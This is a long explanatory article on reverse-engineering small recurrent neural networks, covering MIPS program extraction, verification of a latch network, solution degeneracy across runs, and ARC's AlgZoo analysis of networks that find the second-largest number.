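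**Whole numbers.** States can also lie on a regular lattice. Suppose a single state value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so their largest common divisor is 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 turns the four values into 1, 2, 4 and 5. The missing 3 corresponds to 4.7, which the network never produces. An offset of 1.7 would work equally well, giving 0, 1, 3 and 4. This free choice of offset probably explains constants like 198 and 483 in the program above.

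With several state values, MIPS does the same with areas or volumes to find the lattice's smallest cell. Real states are noisy, so exact division never works, and MIPS needs a tolerance below which a remainder counts as zero. It tries a range of tolerances and again applies the minimum description length principle, keeping the lattice that gives the shortest description of the whole numbers and the leftover errors together.

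Once the states are bits or whole numbers, the network becomes a set of lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a short formula for each one. For bits, it can always list every row whose result is true and join the rows with "or". If only the number of true inputs matters, it also tries a formula based on that number. For whole numbers, it tries a weighted sum first, then every expression of up to six symbols built from a small set of operations, such as addition, multiplication, absolute value and remainder.

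For binary addition, MIPS produced an update equivalent to this, where c and d are the current digits and ^ means XOR:

```
a, b = b ^ c ^ d, b + c + d > 1
output = a
```

This is the ripple-carry adder, which the network evolved for minimum description length also uses. MIPS didn't label b as the carry, so a reader still has to recognise it.

Michaud and colleagues then proved the program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They translated the code by hand and added statements of what must be true on each pass through the loop, including the value of b. Dafny confirmed that the output always equals the sum. The code fixes the length at ten digits, although they describe the result as covering any binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a computer could have tested them all. The proof applies only to the Python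 program, and the network could still differ from it on some untested input.

### What MIPS solved

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of the 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that the RNN had learned, so all 30 failures come from the extraction. Nineteen of the 32 programs use only addition and subtraction (sums of recent inputs, delays, simple physics), the cases that suit the normalisers best. The other 13 include binary addition, running parity and addition modulo 3.

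A task counts as "solved" if its program is correct, even if the program is hard to read. The published program for the sum of the last five inputs is of the long kind, with slightly different starting values. The program for AND keeps two bits of memory and uses a six-clause formula, part of which depends on earlier inputs but never affects the output.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main ways that MIPS fails:

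- **Noisy tables.** In some networks the states almost form a lattice, but a few entries in the lookup table are off by one or more. One example is the task of subtracting the size of the previous number from the size of the current one. A person could often guess the formula from such a table, whereas MIPS needs an exact fit.
- **Continuous variables.** Some networks don't store whole numbers at all, including those that report which digit has been most common so far. The averaging network from earlier shows why this is a problem. After ten steps, its state is a multiple of 1/1,024, and every sequence of ten bits has its own value. A lattice exists, but it only lists the possible histories.

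MIPS may also fail on some tasks because its set of operations is limited. It failed on the running maximum, although a ReLU network can learn that task with a single state value. The operations that Michaud and colleagues define include neither a maximum nor division, so there may be no formula short enough for MIPS to find.

They also gave the 62 tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, and it solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo saw only one input list and one output list of ten numbers each and had three attempts, while each RNN trained on batches of 4,096 sequences for at least 10,000 steps. GPT-4 Turbo's results were erratic. It found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three.

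Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the 30 is weak evidence about current ones. Most of these tasks take only a few lines of Python, and a current model should solve most of them given enough examples to determine the rule. But a program written from examples describes the task, and the network may do something else. A language model would be more useful working on the extracted tables, where it could suggest a formula despite a few wrong entries, or on the weights themselves.

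### Networks with few nonlinear parts

Extraction is easier if the network is built for it. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the activation function from the state update altogether. Each input symbol x has its own weights and biases:

hₜ = Wₓ hₜ₋₁ + bₓ

A finite-state machine is a special case in which the state vector has a single 1, marking the current machine state. Each Wₓ moves that 1 to the position of the next machine state.

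Because every step is linear, a prediction is an exact sum of contributions from each earlier symbol. After "annual reve", the network correctly predicts "n", for "revenue". Without the contribution from "annual", it would predict "r", for "reverse". The network matched an LSTM at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text when it had about 1.28 million parameters (1.58 bits per character against 1.59), but did worse than the LSTM with 80,000 (1.92 against 1.85).

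In an almost-linear RNN, which Brenner and colleagues introduced in 2024, the state itself selects the weights. Of its M units, only P pass through a ReLU, and the rest are linear. The update has the form

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W φ(zₜ₋₁) + h

where φ applies ReLU to the P chosen units and leaves the others alone. As *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) explains, the pattern of active ReLU units divides the state space into 2ᴾ regions, and within each region the network is linear. If all 20 units of a network used ReLU, there would be about a million regions. With two ReLU units there are four, which a reader can label 00, 01, 10 and 11.

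A run of the network then produces a sequence of these labels, which shows how long the network stays in each region and how often it switches. Within a region, solving a set of linear equations gives any point where the state would stop changing and shows whether nearby states move towards it.

The network's own switching points determine these regions, so the observer doesn't choose them. This answers part of Kolen's objection. But the labels alone don't form a finite-state machine, because two states in region 01 can go to different regions at the next step, depending on their exact values. Researchers often use almost-linear RNNs to model chaotic systems, where nearby states soon separate, as they did in Kolen's three-unit network. The label sequence is still a useful summary, but predicting the next label can require the full state.

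## Checking that a reading is correct

A program read from a graph can match the network on every input someone tries and still be wrong about another input, or about how the network gets its answers. Primozic's latch network, which repeats each 1 for two further steps, is small enough to show what each kind of check can find. With 0 standing for his −1, his reading of it is

```
S0, S1 = True, False
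for bit in bits:
    out = (not S0) or S1 or bit
    S0, S1 = not bit, not (S0 or bit)
```

### Checks that sample

The weakest check is to run the network and the program on random inputs and compare their outputs. This tests only the cases that the inputs include. In the example that Primozic printed for this task, the 1s come four steps apart, so a second 1 never arrives during the hold. Running more tests with the same spacing would not cover that case.

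Testing on sequences longer than those in training can expose slow drift, but only if the drift appears within the lengths tried. El-Naggar and colleagues' LSTMs were perfect at twice the training length and failed on every string of 1,000 brackets. Longer sequences also don't test states that the network never visits. For example, the network that outputs −1, −1, 1 in a loop can run forever without reaching its trap.

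Neither check looks inside the network, so two different programs with the same outputs pass equally well. Ablation and direct changes to the state test the role that a reading gives to each part. For the latch, the program makes specific predictions:

- With S1 fixed at false, the network should repeat each 1 for one further step instead of two.
- With S0 fixed at true, S1 also stays false after the first step, so the output should simply copy the input.
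- Writing (true, true) into the states during a run of 0s should produce a single 1 that no input caused.

Ablation can mislead when a network computes the same thing along two paths. The pruned delay network has two parallel paths from its state to its output. Removing either one should leave the output's sign correct, so someone who removed them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

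A more systematic test is to run the network on two inputs, copy part of the state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the program predicts. The share of swaps that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that more than one explanation can get a perfect score. They trained non-recurrent networks on logic functions, using networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

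Several parts of that network could each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in a single part could be read as gates in several consistent ways. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables. Each algorithm scored 100% with more than one set of neurons. Pruning should remove much of this ambiguity because it leaves fewer parts to choose from, but the delay network's two paths show that some can remain.

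Rebuilding the network by hand catches explanations that are too vague to run. Three Ameo neurons with whole-number weights are enough for the latch:

new S0 = A(input)

new S1 = A(−S0 − input − 3)

output = A(−S0 + S1 + input + 4)

If the hand-built network matches the trained one, the explanation contains enough detail to do the task. The trained network could still work differently, just as the two parity networks described earlier produce the same outputs in different ways. A stricter test replaces one trained neuron at a time with its hand-built version, so each replacement has to work with the values from the remaining trained neurons.

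### Six cases for every sequence

Exhaustive comparison and proof by induction can cover every input sequence, but both need an exact specification to compare the network with. In the latch's task description, a 1 locks the output at 1 for the next two steps, whatever the input. This is not exact enough, because it leaves unclear what a second 1 should do during the hold. "Whatever the input" could mean that the network should ignore it, but the rule applies to every 1, so the second could also start a new hold.

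To compare a network with a specification, start both in their initial states, apply each possible input, and check that the outputs agree. Repeat this from every new pair of states until no new pair appears. The latch reaches only three patterns, and each can be named by the number of steps left in the hold: 0 for (true, false), 2 for (false, false) and 1 for (true, true). With two possible inputs, that makes six cases:

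| Steps left | Input | Output | Next, in the network | Next, if a 1 restarts the hold | Next, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **0** |

Both specifications give the output shown in each row, but their next states differ in the fourth and sixth rows. The network matches the restart reading in all six.

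For that reading, the table is also a proof by induction. The network starts with 0 steps left, which is correct. If its state is correct before a step, the table shows that the output and the next state are correct too. Every next state is one of the three already covered, so the result holds for sequences of any length.

Under the other reading, the comparison finds an error on the input 1, 1, 0, 0. After the second 1, the network has two steps left and the specification has one. After the first 0, they have one and none. On the second 0, the network outputs 1 and the specification outputs 0:

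| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if a 1 restarts the hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if it does not | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither the printed example nor the original version of the task uses the two rows where the readings differ. Mordvintsev trained state machines on the input 00100001000 and got the same three-state diagram in all 1,000 runs. But his diagrams show only the four of six transitions that the training string used. Each missing transition could lead to any of three states and output either 0 or 1, so 36 different three-state machines fit that diagram. The missing transitions may have differed between the 1,000 runs.

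The program that generated Primozic's training data would show which reading he intended, provided that it sometimes produced 1s close together. Without that program, a check can show that the network implements the restart rule, but not that this rule was the intended task.

Comparing outputs can also be exhaustive if the tester knows how many states the network has. The latch has two binary state nodes, so it has at most four states, and its specification has three. Suppose we group these seven states by the outputs they give for every possible next input, then for every possible pair of inputs, and so on. If adding one more input splits no group, adding further inputs won't split any either. Seven states allow at most six splits, so any difference between the network and the specification appears on some sequence of six bits or fewer. Running all 64 six-bit sequences would therefore show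 whether their outputs always match, without examining the network's internals.

### States that cannot be listed

That guarantee no longer holds when a state can take many values. Weiss and colleagues point out that an RNN can be treated as a deterministic state machine, but the machine may have infinitely many states. In the averaging network described earlier, for example, every history produces a different value.

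Computer arithmetic gives a network a finite number of possible states, but usually too many to check one by one. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could check every state of a network whose state is one such number. A network with two such numbers has about 18 billion billion possible states.

Searching for counterexamples can still reveal errors in a network, but it can't rule them out. Weiss and colleagues run every suspected counterexample through the real network, so any error they report is genuine.

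For a counter, a formula can replace the list of states, as in the proofs for networks evolved for minimum description length. These proofs assume that the stored number is exact, so they don't cover a trained network whose steps are slightly unequal. Similarly, a proof about a program translated from a network doesn't cover the network itself. For example, the Dafny proof of MIPS's binary adder applies only to the Python code.

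A network can pass an exhaustive check of its gates and still fail. For example, the Ameo parity neuron with weights of 0.9 and a bias of −1 gives the right sign in all four rows of the XOR table when its stored value is exactly 1 or −1. But when the stored value and the input are equal, it outputs −0.8, and the next step uses this value instead of the −1 in the table. As shown earlier, seven false inputs in a row are enough to turn "even" into "odd".

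The latch avoids this problem because it has no loop that carries old values forward indefinitely. If its graph has the same connections as the program, S0 depends only on the last input and S1 only on the last two. The output therefore depends only on the current input and the two before it, even when the stored values are inexact. From the third step on, the starting values have no effect. Running the real network on all eight three-bit sequences and checking the output at every step therefore shows how it behaves on sequences of every length.

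For networks with loops, the check must cover ranges of values. The neuron described earlier weights its own previous value by 4. With no other input and no bias, it turns any stored value from 0.75 to 1 into exactly 1, and any from -1 to -0.75 into exactly -1. If every value in each range leads to the range that the program predicts, induction works for the real network as well as for the program.

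The faulty parity neuron fails this test because a false input changes a stored value of −0.8 to −0.62, which is outside the starting range of −1 to −0.8. When neither a formula nor ranges work, ARC's alternative is a mechanistic estimate, which deduces a network's accuracy from its weights.

### Would another run give the same graph?

All these checks apply to one trained network. Another run might produce a different graph that passes them just as well.

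This can happen even with a single state. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a network that receives a number once and has to output it after a delay τ. Nothing constrains the output at other times. In a linear network with one continuously changing state, an input weight b, a recurrent weight w and an output weight of 1, the output after the delay is correct if

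b · e^((w − 1)τ) = 1

The network with w = 1 and b = 1 holds the number. The network with w = 0.5, b = 2.72 and a delay of 2 stores a number that is too large, which then shrinks to the right size at the right moment. Both networks have three edges and solve the same task, but they do it in different ways.

In larger linear networks, Qian and Pehlevan found that the choice between such solutions depends on what training penalises. Gradient descent from small weights and a penalty on weights both favour a single lasting signal. A penalty on activity favours chains that pass a weak signal through many directions of the state and amplify it shortly before the output. The most active directions in these chains were not the ones that most affected the output, so someone who plotted only the strongest signals could miss the mechanism. Small direct changes to the state would reveal it.

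Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much solutions vary across 3,400 RNNs. They call this variation solution degeneracy. The four tasks were remembering the last nonzero value on each input channel, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random weights until all reached a similar error, then compared them in three ways:

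- **Behaviour.** They tested the networks on sequences twice as long as in training, or with twice the delay in the comparison task, and took the standard deviation of the errors.
- **Dynamics.** For each network, they fitted a matrix A that predicts the next hidden activity from recent activity. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C, where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
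- **Weights.** The distance between two recurrent weight tables is the smallest value of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all ways P of renumbering the neurons.

To see how much of the difference in dynamics between networks was measurement noise, Huang and colleagues split the recorded activity of single networks in half and compared the halves. The 95% ranges for the distance between halves ran from 0.006–0.009 in one setting to 0.057–0.102 in another. Distances between different networks were about ten times as large on average, so the networks had learned measurably different dynamics even though they did equally well in training.

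Four factors changed how alike the networks were:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| L1 or low-rank penalty | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it starts with. The experiments that measured the effect of network size held feature learning constant. With ordinary training, wider networks learned features more weakly, so they had less similar dynamics on the channel-memory task.

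The L1 result suggests that a sparsity penalty makes separate runs more alike, but bonsai networks are small and their tasks are easy, which should make their dynamics vary more. The similarity in weights under L1 may also be partly an artefact, because L1 shrinks weights, and two tables of small weights are closer together by this measure even if their edges differ. Huang and colleagues mostly used 128-unit networks and did not compare pruned graphs, but Liu and colleagues found that two sparse networks with the same starting edges and weights ended up with very different graphs.

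In an article about the same work, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that researchers who want to find shared mechanisms use larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks. A large network's graph seems too big to read unless someone prunes the network afterwards, as Branwen suggested.

An average distance also can't show how many distinct solutions there are. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, but only a handful of classes of them. If that holds here, a moderate number of runs would find the common ones. For example, a solution that occurs in a fifth of runs has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 14 runs.

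Repeated runs with the same settings can still miss solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if its activity could be predicted from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the same tasks without the resting points that RNNs usually use for memory, and sometimes did better than networks with the usual solution under difficult new conditions.

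Some features may also recur across runs while others change. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of neurons behind one slow rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs, although the networks' overall structures differed. The paper argues that telling a robust mechanism from an accident of one run requires several independent runs. Primozic published only one graph per task.

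### When two networks share an interpretation

Comparing runs requires a rule for when two networks count as using the same method. Requiring their edges to match is too strict, because flipping the sign of a state changes the weights but not the method. Requiring only their outputs to match is too loose, because all correct networks would then be equivalent.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their method uses a sample. To compare two networks, it creates variants of each by altering parts that do not affect the network's behaviour on the task. It then checks whether one variant's hidden values are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the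 other network. It measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of values into the other.

If the two networks share an interpretation, variants should be closer to their own relatives about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If they are always closer to their own relatives, the score is 0. The method doesn't require knowing either interpretation.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on Transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of variants of the same solution scored high, pairs from different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting solution averaged 0.01. The score therefore distinguished sorting from counting and also reflected some of the differences among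 sorting solutions.

The method also worked on trained language models. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families use different circuits to identify which person in a sentence should receive something. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, and 0.13 between them.

Sun and Toneva did not test RNNs, and the method would be poorly suited to a pruned graph because it needs parts that can change without affecting behaviour, and pruning removes those parts. It might work better on bonsai networks before pruning.

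For graphs this small, a person can compare the methods directly. Here is another way to build the latch:

```
last, before_last = False, False
for bit in bits:
    out = bit or last or before_last
    last, before_last = bit, last
```

This program gives the same outputs as Primozic's on every sequence, and a single Ameo neuron can still compute the output. The program stores the last two bits separately, so it uses four state patterns, while the trained network uses three. It also needs fewer connections. Not counting the final layer, its graph has five solid edges, and a graph of Primozic's program has six.

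Whether these two programs are the same algorithm depends on how detailed the interpretation is. Sun and Toneva point out that all networks with the same behaviour share an interpretation that treats the whole network as a single step, but only networks with the same weights share one that gives the exact circuit.

If a finite-state machine can meet an exact specification, the smallest one that does is unique apart from the names of its states. In the second latch program, the patterns "last bit 1, earlier bit 0" and "both bits 1" always lead to the same outputs, and merging them leaves the same three states as in the trained network. So the three-state machine can fairly be called *the* machine for the restart rule, but Primozic's graph is only one way to implement it, and not the smallest.

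## Where full understanding stops: networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Checking six cases was enough for the latch because it never makes a mistake. Most trained networks are sometimes wrong, and a complete explanation has to account for their mistakes too. In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of RNNs and Transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, partly to show how hard this is. The largest network ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has studied closely has 432, and ARC could not fully explain it.

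The release contributed to a debate over whether full reverse-engineering is worth attempting. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why it was giving up that goal for more directly practical work. ARC thinks researchers who still pursue full reverse-engineering have put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

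### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on RNNs that read n numbers and report the position of the second largest. For 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position. A programmer might write:

```
largest = second = float("-inf")
largest_at = second_at = None
for position, x in enumerate(numbers):
    if x > largest:
        second, second_at = largest, largest_at
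        largest, largest_at = x, position
    elif x > second:
        second, second_at = x, position
```

The program has to store two values and two positions. It needs the position of the largest number because a new largest number turns the old one into the second largest.

The network M(d,n) has d ReLU neurons and no biases. It starts from a state of all zeros and computes

hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ)

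scores = U hₙ

After the last number, it gives each position a score, and the highest score is its answer. V has d weights, W has d² and U has nd, so the total is d + d² + nd:

| Network | Weights in V, W and U | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 2 + 4 + 4 | 10 | 99.99% |
| M(4,3) | 4 + 16 + 12 | 32 | 98.5% |
| M(16,10) | 16 + 256 + 160 | 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are for numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

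ARC trained these networks to minimise prediction error with a small amount of weight decay, which shrinks weights much as an L2 penalty does but rarely makes them zero. The networks are therefore dense, and a graph of M(16,10) would show about 16 recurrent edges per neuron. Truth tables don't help because the inputs are real numbers. AlgZoo tests whether people can explain what ordinary training produces, so failing to explain a network with 432 parameters does not mean that a pruned network with 16 neurons would be just as hard. Training a bonsai network on the same task would give a fairer comparison, but nobody appears to have published one.

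### An explanation as an estimate

For ARC, explaining why a network does well means estimating its accuracy mechanistically, by deduction from the weights rather than by running the network on samples. M(16,10) chooses among ten positions, so a very crude estimate, made without looking at the weights, is 10%. ARC has two ways of judging better estimates.

**Squared error for a given amount of computation.** The alternative to a mechanistic estimate is to run the network on N random sequences and count the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/N. For M(16,10), 1,000 sequences typically give an error of about 0.7 percentage points and take about 2.9 million multiplications. A mechanistic estimate has to get as close with the same amount of computation. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always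 do this if it also receives suitable advice about the network. A guess of 95% would be nearly right for this network, so ARC adds enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy, and averages the squared error over many noisy copies.

**Surprise accounting.** This counts, in bits, what an explanation had to check plus what it leaves unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed both halves of the circuit, a final gate joins the halves, and the output is true for all 256 possible inputs. The count falls as the explanation improves:

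| What the explanation notices | Bits checked | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR of two random bits is true three quarters of the time, so once the reader knows the final gate is an OR, each of the 256 true outputs carries log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits of information. The third explanation barely improves the total, but it leads to the fourth, which shows that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so their OR is always true.

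ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. By this rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if nothing shorter exists. Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it scores explanations of an existing network instead of choosing a network to fit some data. The total surprise depends on what one treats as random. For example, noticing the OR takes one bit only if AND and OR are the only options and are equally likely.

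### Ten parameters

M(2,2) reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to point to the smaller. ARC first rescales its neurons. Multiplying everything that enters a ReLU neuron by a positive number, and dividing the weights that leave it by the same number, changes nothing in the output. This makes the two input weights exactly 1 and −1. The recurrent weights then have this pattern:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
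|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | −p | q |
| To neuron 2 | r | −s |

Here p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. If x is positive, only neuron 1 is active after the first step, with the value x. After the second step,

neuron 1 = ReLU(y − px)

neuron 2 = ReLU(rx − y)

Neuron 1 raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and neuron 2 does the reverse. The second score minus the first is therefore B × neuron 2 − A × neuron 1, where A and B are positive. There are three cases:

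| Value of y | Active neurons | Second score minus first |
|---|---|---|
| Below px | 2 | B(rx − y), always positive |
| Between px and rx | 1 and 2 | (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y |
| Above rx | 1 | A(px − y), always negative |

The first and third cases are always right, because p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. In the middle case, the network changes its answer at y = x(Ap + Br)/(A + B), but it should change at y = x. Training has brought the ratio (Ap + Br)/(A + B) to within about 1/2,048 of 1. Negative values of x give three more cases of the same kind.

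The network is wrong only when the point (x, y) lies between those two lines, in one of two thin wedges, one for positive x and one for negative x. The lines have slopes near 1 that differ by 1/2,048, so each wedge spans about 1/4,096 of a radian and the two together cover about 1/2,048. Pairs of normal numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of pairs to estimate the rate as well, because even a sample of 13,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no errors.

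ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of the two coefficients, the one on x or the one on y, is larger in each of the four outer cases
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two middle cases, at 11 bits each, because 2¹¹ is 2,048

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. The 4 bits for comparisons may be unnecessary, because in the derivation above those comparisons follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights. Without them, the total would be 36. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that selected the network, since training probably had to bring about the two near-equalities. It didn't measure that optimisation independently, so "full understanding" is a judgement even for ten parameters.

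The analysis also shows how to improve the network. Setting p, q, r and s all to 1 makes the ratio exactly 1, and the network is then always right.

### Thirty-two parameters

Going through the cases one by one soon becomes impractical. The source code of *candle-mi 0.1.9*, a library that can analyse AlgZoo models, gives an upper limit of 2^(dn) linear regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons over all the steps. This limit is 16 for M(2,2), where only six regions occur, and 4,096 for M(4,3). A computer could list them all, but an explanation that used even one bit for each of thousands of regions would be longer than the network, since all of M(4,3) takes only 1,024 bits at 32 bits per weight.

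ARC shortened the work with approximate symmetries, which let one calculation replace several. The hand-built M(2,2) has an exact symmetry. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of its two neurons and reverses both scores. This is correct because the sign change makes the smaller number the larger. Checking the cases with positive x therefore also gives the results for negative x. In a trained network the two sets of results match only roughly, and the estimate has to allow for the difference.

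Notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton contain the full analysis of M(4,3). Hilton gives two estimates, which use different amounts of computation depending on how many of the symmetries they exploit. Both are about as efficient as sampling, whereas the estimate for M(2,2) was far more efficient. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis again led to a better network, built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy, compared with about 98.5% for the original.

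### Five neurons out of sixteen

For M(16,10), the limit on linear regions is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. ARC looked instead for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to receive almost nothing from the other 14. Rounding their weights gives

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum of the two old values, m, cannot be negative because neither value can be, so the new n₂ equals m. ARC uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to show that the new n₄ equals max(x, m) − m. The new sum is therefore max(x, m). Since the sum starts at 0, it is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

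Three more neurons read from this pair:

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

By the same identity, n₇ is the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 uses only the old n₂, which does not yet include the previous number. So n₆ is the maximum of everything except the previous number, again minus the latest one. In n₁, the old values of n₆ and n₇ combine to leave out the number before that. On the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the five neurons take these values:

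| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

ARC calls these features leave-one-out maxima. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the third row, neuron 6 leaves out 1.2. Adding back the latest number, 0.3, gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the second-largest number so far.

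ARC extended this pattern by hand to build a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 99% accuracy. Some of the error may come from the 0 in the running maximum, which hides the second-largest number when that number is negative. This happens when at most one of the ten numbers is positive, or in 11 of every 1,024 sequences (1.1%).

### What blocks the rest

The hand-built network shows one way to do the task, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so the trained network can't be a copy. ARC could read five of those 16 because their weights were nearly sparse, even without a sparsity penalty. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections.

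Even the five formulas are only approximate. Each weight that ARC rounded to 0 or 1 introduces a small error, and neuron 1 inherits errors from the four neurons that feed into it. These errors matter because the network probably fails mostly when the second and third largest numbers are close. In ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution, those two are about 0.35 apart on average but often much closer, and then a small leftover weight can decide the answer. An account that ignores the leftover weights therefore cannot explain why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than 93% or 98%.

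A strict proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these leftovers, which usually makes its guarantee very loose. ARC prefers to treat leftovers as random until someone points out a pattern in them, just as people assume a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. On a small Transformer that finds the largest of several numbers, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds other researchers had proved. But in M(16,10) the unexplained part includes 11 neurons that contribute much of the network's performance, and treating their weights as random would predict a far worse network.

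Checking every region isn't an alternative. The 432 weights take at most 13,824 bits, so an explanation that uses one bit per region would be larger than the network if it covered more than 13,824 regions. ARC expects that a good estimate will have to combine features like the running maximum with the symmetry methods that worked on M(4,3), and that an algorithm will have to do most of this work.

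### What readers found

Readers of the post soon tried M(16,10) themselves. In a comment on ARC's post, one of them fitted the recurrent input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with the formula

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and δ is how long ago M arrived. The fit had an R² of 0.992, which means that it accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though the figure was nearer 0.95 for some subsets. It agrees with ARC's formula for neuron 6, which depends on the second-largest number only if the largest came one step earlier. The reader had a partial account of how the weights produce this behaviour, but had not examined the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

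Another comment reported that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the accuracy to 100% and made the network easier to study. Martin Keane recorded which ReLU units are active at each step after the two numbers arrive and found that the pattern is quite stable. Once the active units are known, every remaining step is linear, so the steps can be combined into a single matrix and studied with ordinary linear algebra. Each pair of positions has a different matrix, for a total of 90.

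The main growth factor of these matrices is between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second largest does. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. This may be the missing explanation of how the network tracks positions.

A respondent asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy. That would require deducing the correlations from the weights, because so far they had only been observed in the running network. The simplified inputs are another obstacle. The network makes no mistakes when only two numbers are nonzero, so its 4.7% error rate on real inputs must come from interference by the other eight. An estimate would need to predict this interference, but the active-unit method leaves it out.

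### Progress on random networks

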